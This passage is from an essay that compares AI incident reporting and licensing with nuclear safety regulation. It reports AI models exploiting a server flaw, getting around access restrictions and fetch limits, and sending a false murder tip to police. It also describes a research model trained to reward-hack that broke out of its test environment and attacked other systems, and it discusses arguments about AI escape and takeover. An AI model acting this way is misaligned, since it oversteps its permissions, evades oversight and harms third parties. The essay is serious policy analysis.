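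In October, the company disclosed a set of less serious actions on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
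- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In the case that attracted the most attention, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip went to spam, so homicide investigators never saw it.

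ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable." Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to discover the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline, which would normally start at discovery, would have saved at most nine days. Catching the tip sooner would have required a person or software to check the model's actions as they happened.

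SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, but the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't apply to a false tip that harmed nobody. Nuclear operators report many harmless events because the same kind of event could start an accident at another plant.

Anthropic didn't name most of the organizations involved and left out some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. INPO also keeps secrets, but it shares the details with the people who run similar plants. The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. AI companies have the same reason as utilities to want no accidents anywhere in their industry, but they compete directly for customers and staff, so they have more to lose by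 being frank.

### Licensing before release

Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. This is close to licensing, which Russell called for in his June 2026 Guardian column. In a January interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said companies should have to prove that a superintelligence is safe and benefits people. He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

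The owner of a planned nuclear plant has to make the case that it will be safe. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, explain that writing the documents makes the owner reason about the plant, weigh alternative designs and show why the chosen one is safe. They oppose using language models to write license applications because the owner would then have the documents without having done the reasoning. AI companies could face a worse version of this problem. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind the company's safety reports, and that they might manipulate the evidence.

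Russell doubts that governments will act in time. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he recalls the head of an AI company telling him in private that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in November 2026 that an AI Chernobyl was coming.

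Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that regulation has to wait for a disaster. INPO and WANO were founded after accidents, but Congress set up licensing for private reactors in 1954, before any commercial American plant existed, so no existing industry had to stop selling its product.

A different flaw in early licensing was that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1973 James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, said he would oppose publishing the *Reactor Safety Study* if it showed even one death. Congress gave regulation to a separate agency, the NRC, in 1975. A government that regulates AI while wanting its country to win an AI race could have the same conflict of interest.

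### What strict rules cost

Opponents of licensing point to nuclear power as a warning. American reactors became far more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, and critics blamed much of the increase on regulators who kept changing requirements during construction. Utilities that couldn't build reactors often burned coal instead. In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. If they were right, people also died because excessive caution kept reactors from being built.

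Critics particularly dislike two principles of radiation protection. One is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. The other is that plants must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Suppose a dose of 1,000 millisieverts gives a person a 5% chance of a fatal cancer. Under the first principle, a dose of 1 millisievert carries a 0.005% chance, and if a million people each received it, 50 would die. Halving the dose would save 25 of them on paper, and halving it again would save another 12 or 13. A plant can always pay for a further reduction, so how far it must go depends on what counts as reasonable.

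Guerra and Khlaaf defend both principles and say nobody has a well-tested replacement. They also describe how AI companies' demand for electricity has added to the pressure to loosen nuclear rules. The companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop.

Economic conditions and accidents held nuclear power back, as well as regulation. Utilities were already canceling orders before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates rose. American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40% after the accident, according to Astral Codex Ten. An AI company that opposes licensing to protect its market might lose more of that market to one bad accident than to licensing.

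Delay would still do harm if AI is as useful as its developers hope. Suppose a system would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and licensing delays it by two years. Then 20,000 more people die. With 8 billion people alive, the license saves as many lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 400,000. Russell would consider the delay well worth it, while someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible would count only the 20,000 deaths. The comparison also assumes that nobody builds the same system elsewhere without a license.

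Licensing each AI model separately would work poorly, because a model may be out of date before a regulator finishes reviewing it. Anthropic suggests in its policy that one safety analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that smaller developers should be spared unnecessary work. The first suggestion resembles approving a standard reactor design once and building it many times, but it works only if the models in a category are similar in the ways that affect safety.

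### Learning from disaster, or having only one chance

The nuclear industry learned much of what it knows from accidents it survived. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this way of learning won't work for superintelligence, because humanity gets only one try. People elsewhere can study what went wrong after a reactor explodes, but if a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the failure or set up an equivalent of WANO.

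An optimist can reply that superintelligence won't arrive without warning. Weaker systems will deceive people, break out of tests and cause minor harm first, and developers will learn what to fix from each incident. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Afterward, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did nothing as severe. Researchers learned something about a cause of dangerous behavior without anyone getting hurt, much as the engineers in Idaho did when they deliberately destroyed small reactor cores.

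But the same incidents show how people can fail to act on a warning. In its early investigation, Anthropic blamed the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task and their tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. The company had already described both faults in reports on earlier models, yet it relied on an outside company's test environment to keep the models off the internet, and took months to notice that the environment hadn't done so.

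Even a company that acted on every warning could learn only about failures that weaker systems can produce, just as the Chicago pile did not reveal the problem of xenon. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that weaker AI systems will help by doing safety research, as some people hope, because people have no good way to judge whether a proposed solution works, and an AI able to solve the problem would already have to be very capable and very well aligned.

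Their argument is strongest if the first uncontrollable system appears suddenly and its first serious failure can't be reversed. If control weakens gradually, with failures that people can notice and reverse, developers could learn from those failures as nuclear operators did. Developers would have to detect incidents much faster than they did in 2026, and be willing to delay the next model until they had fixed the cause.
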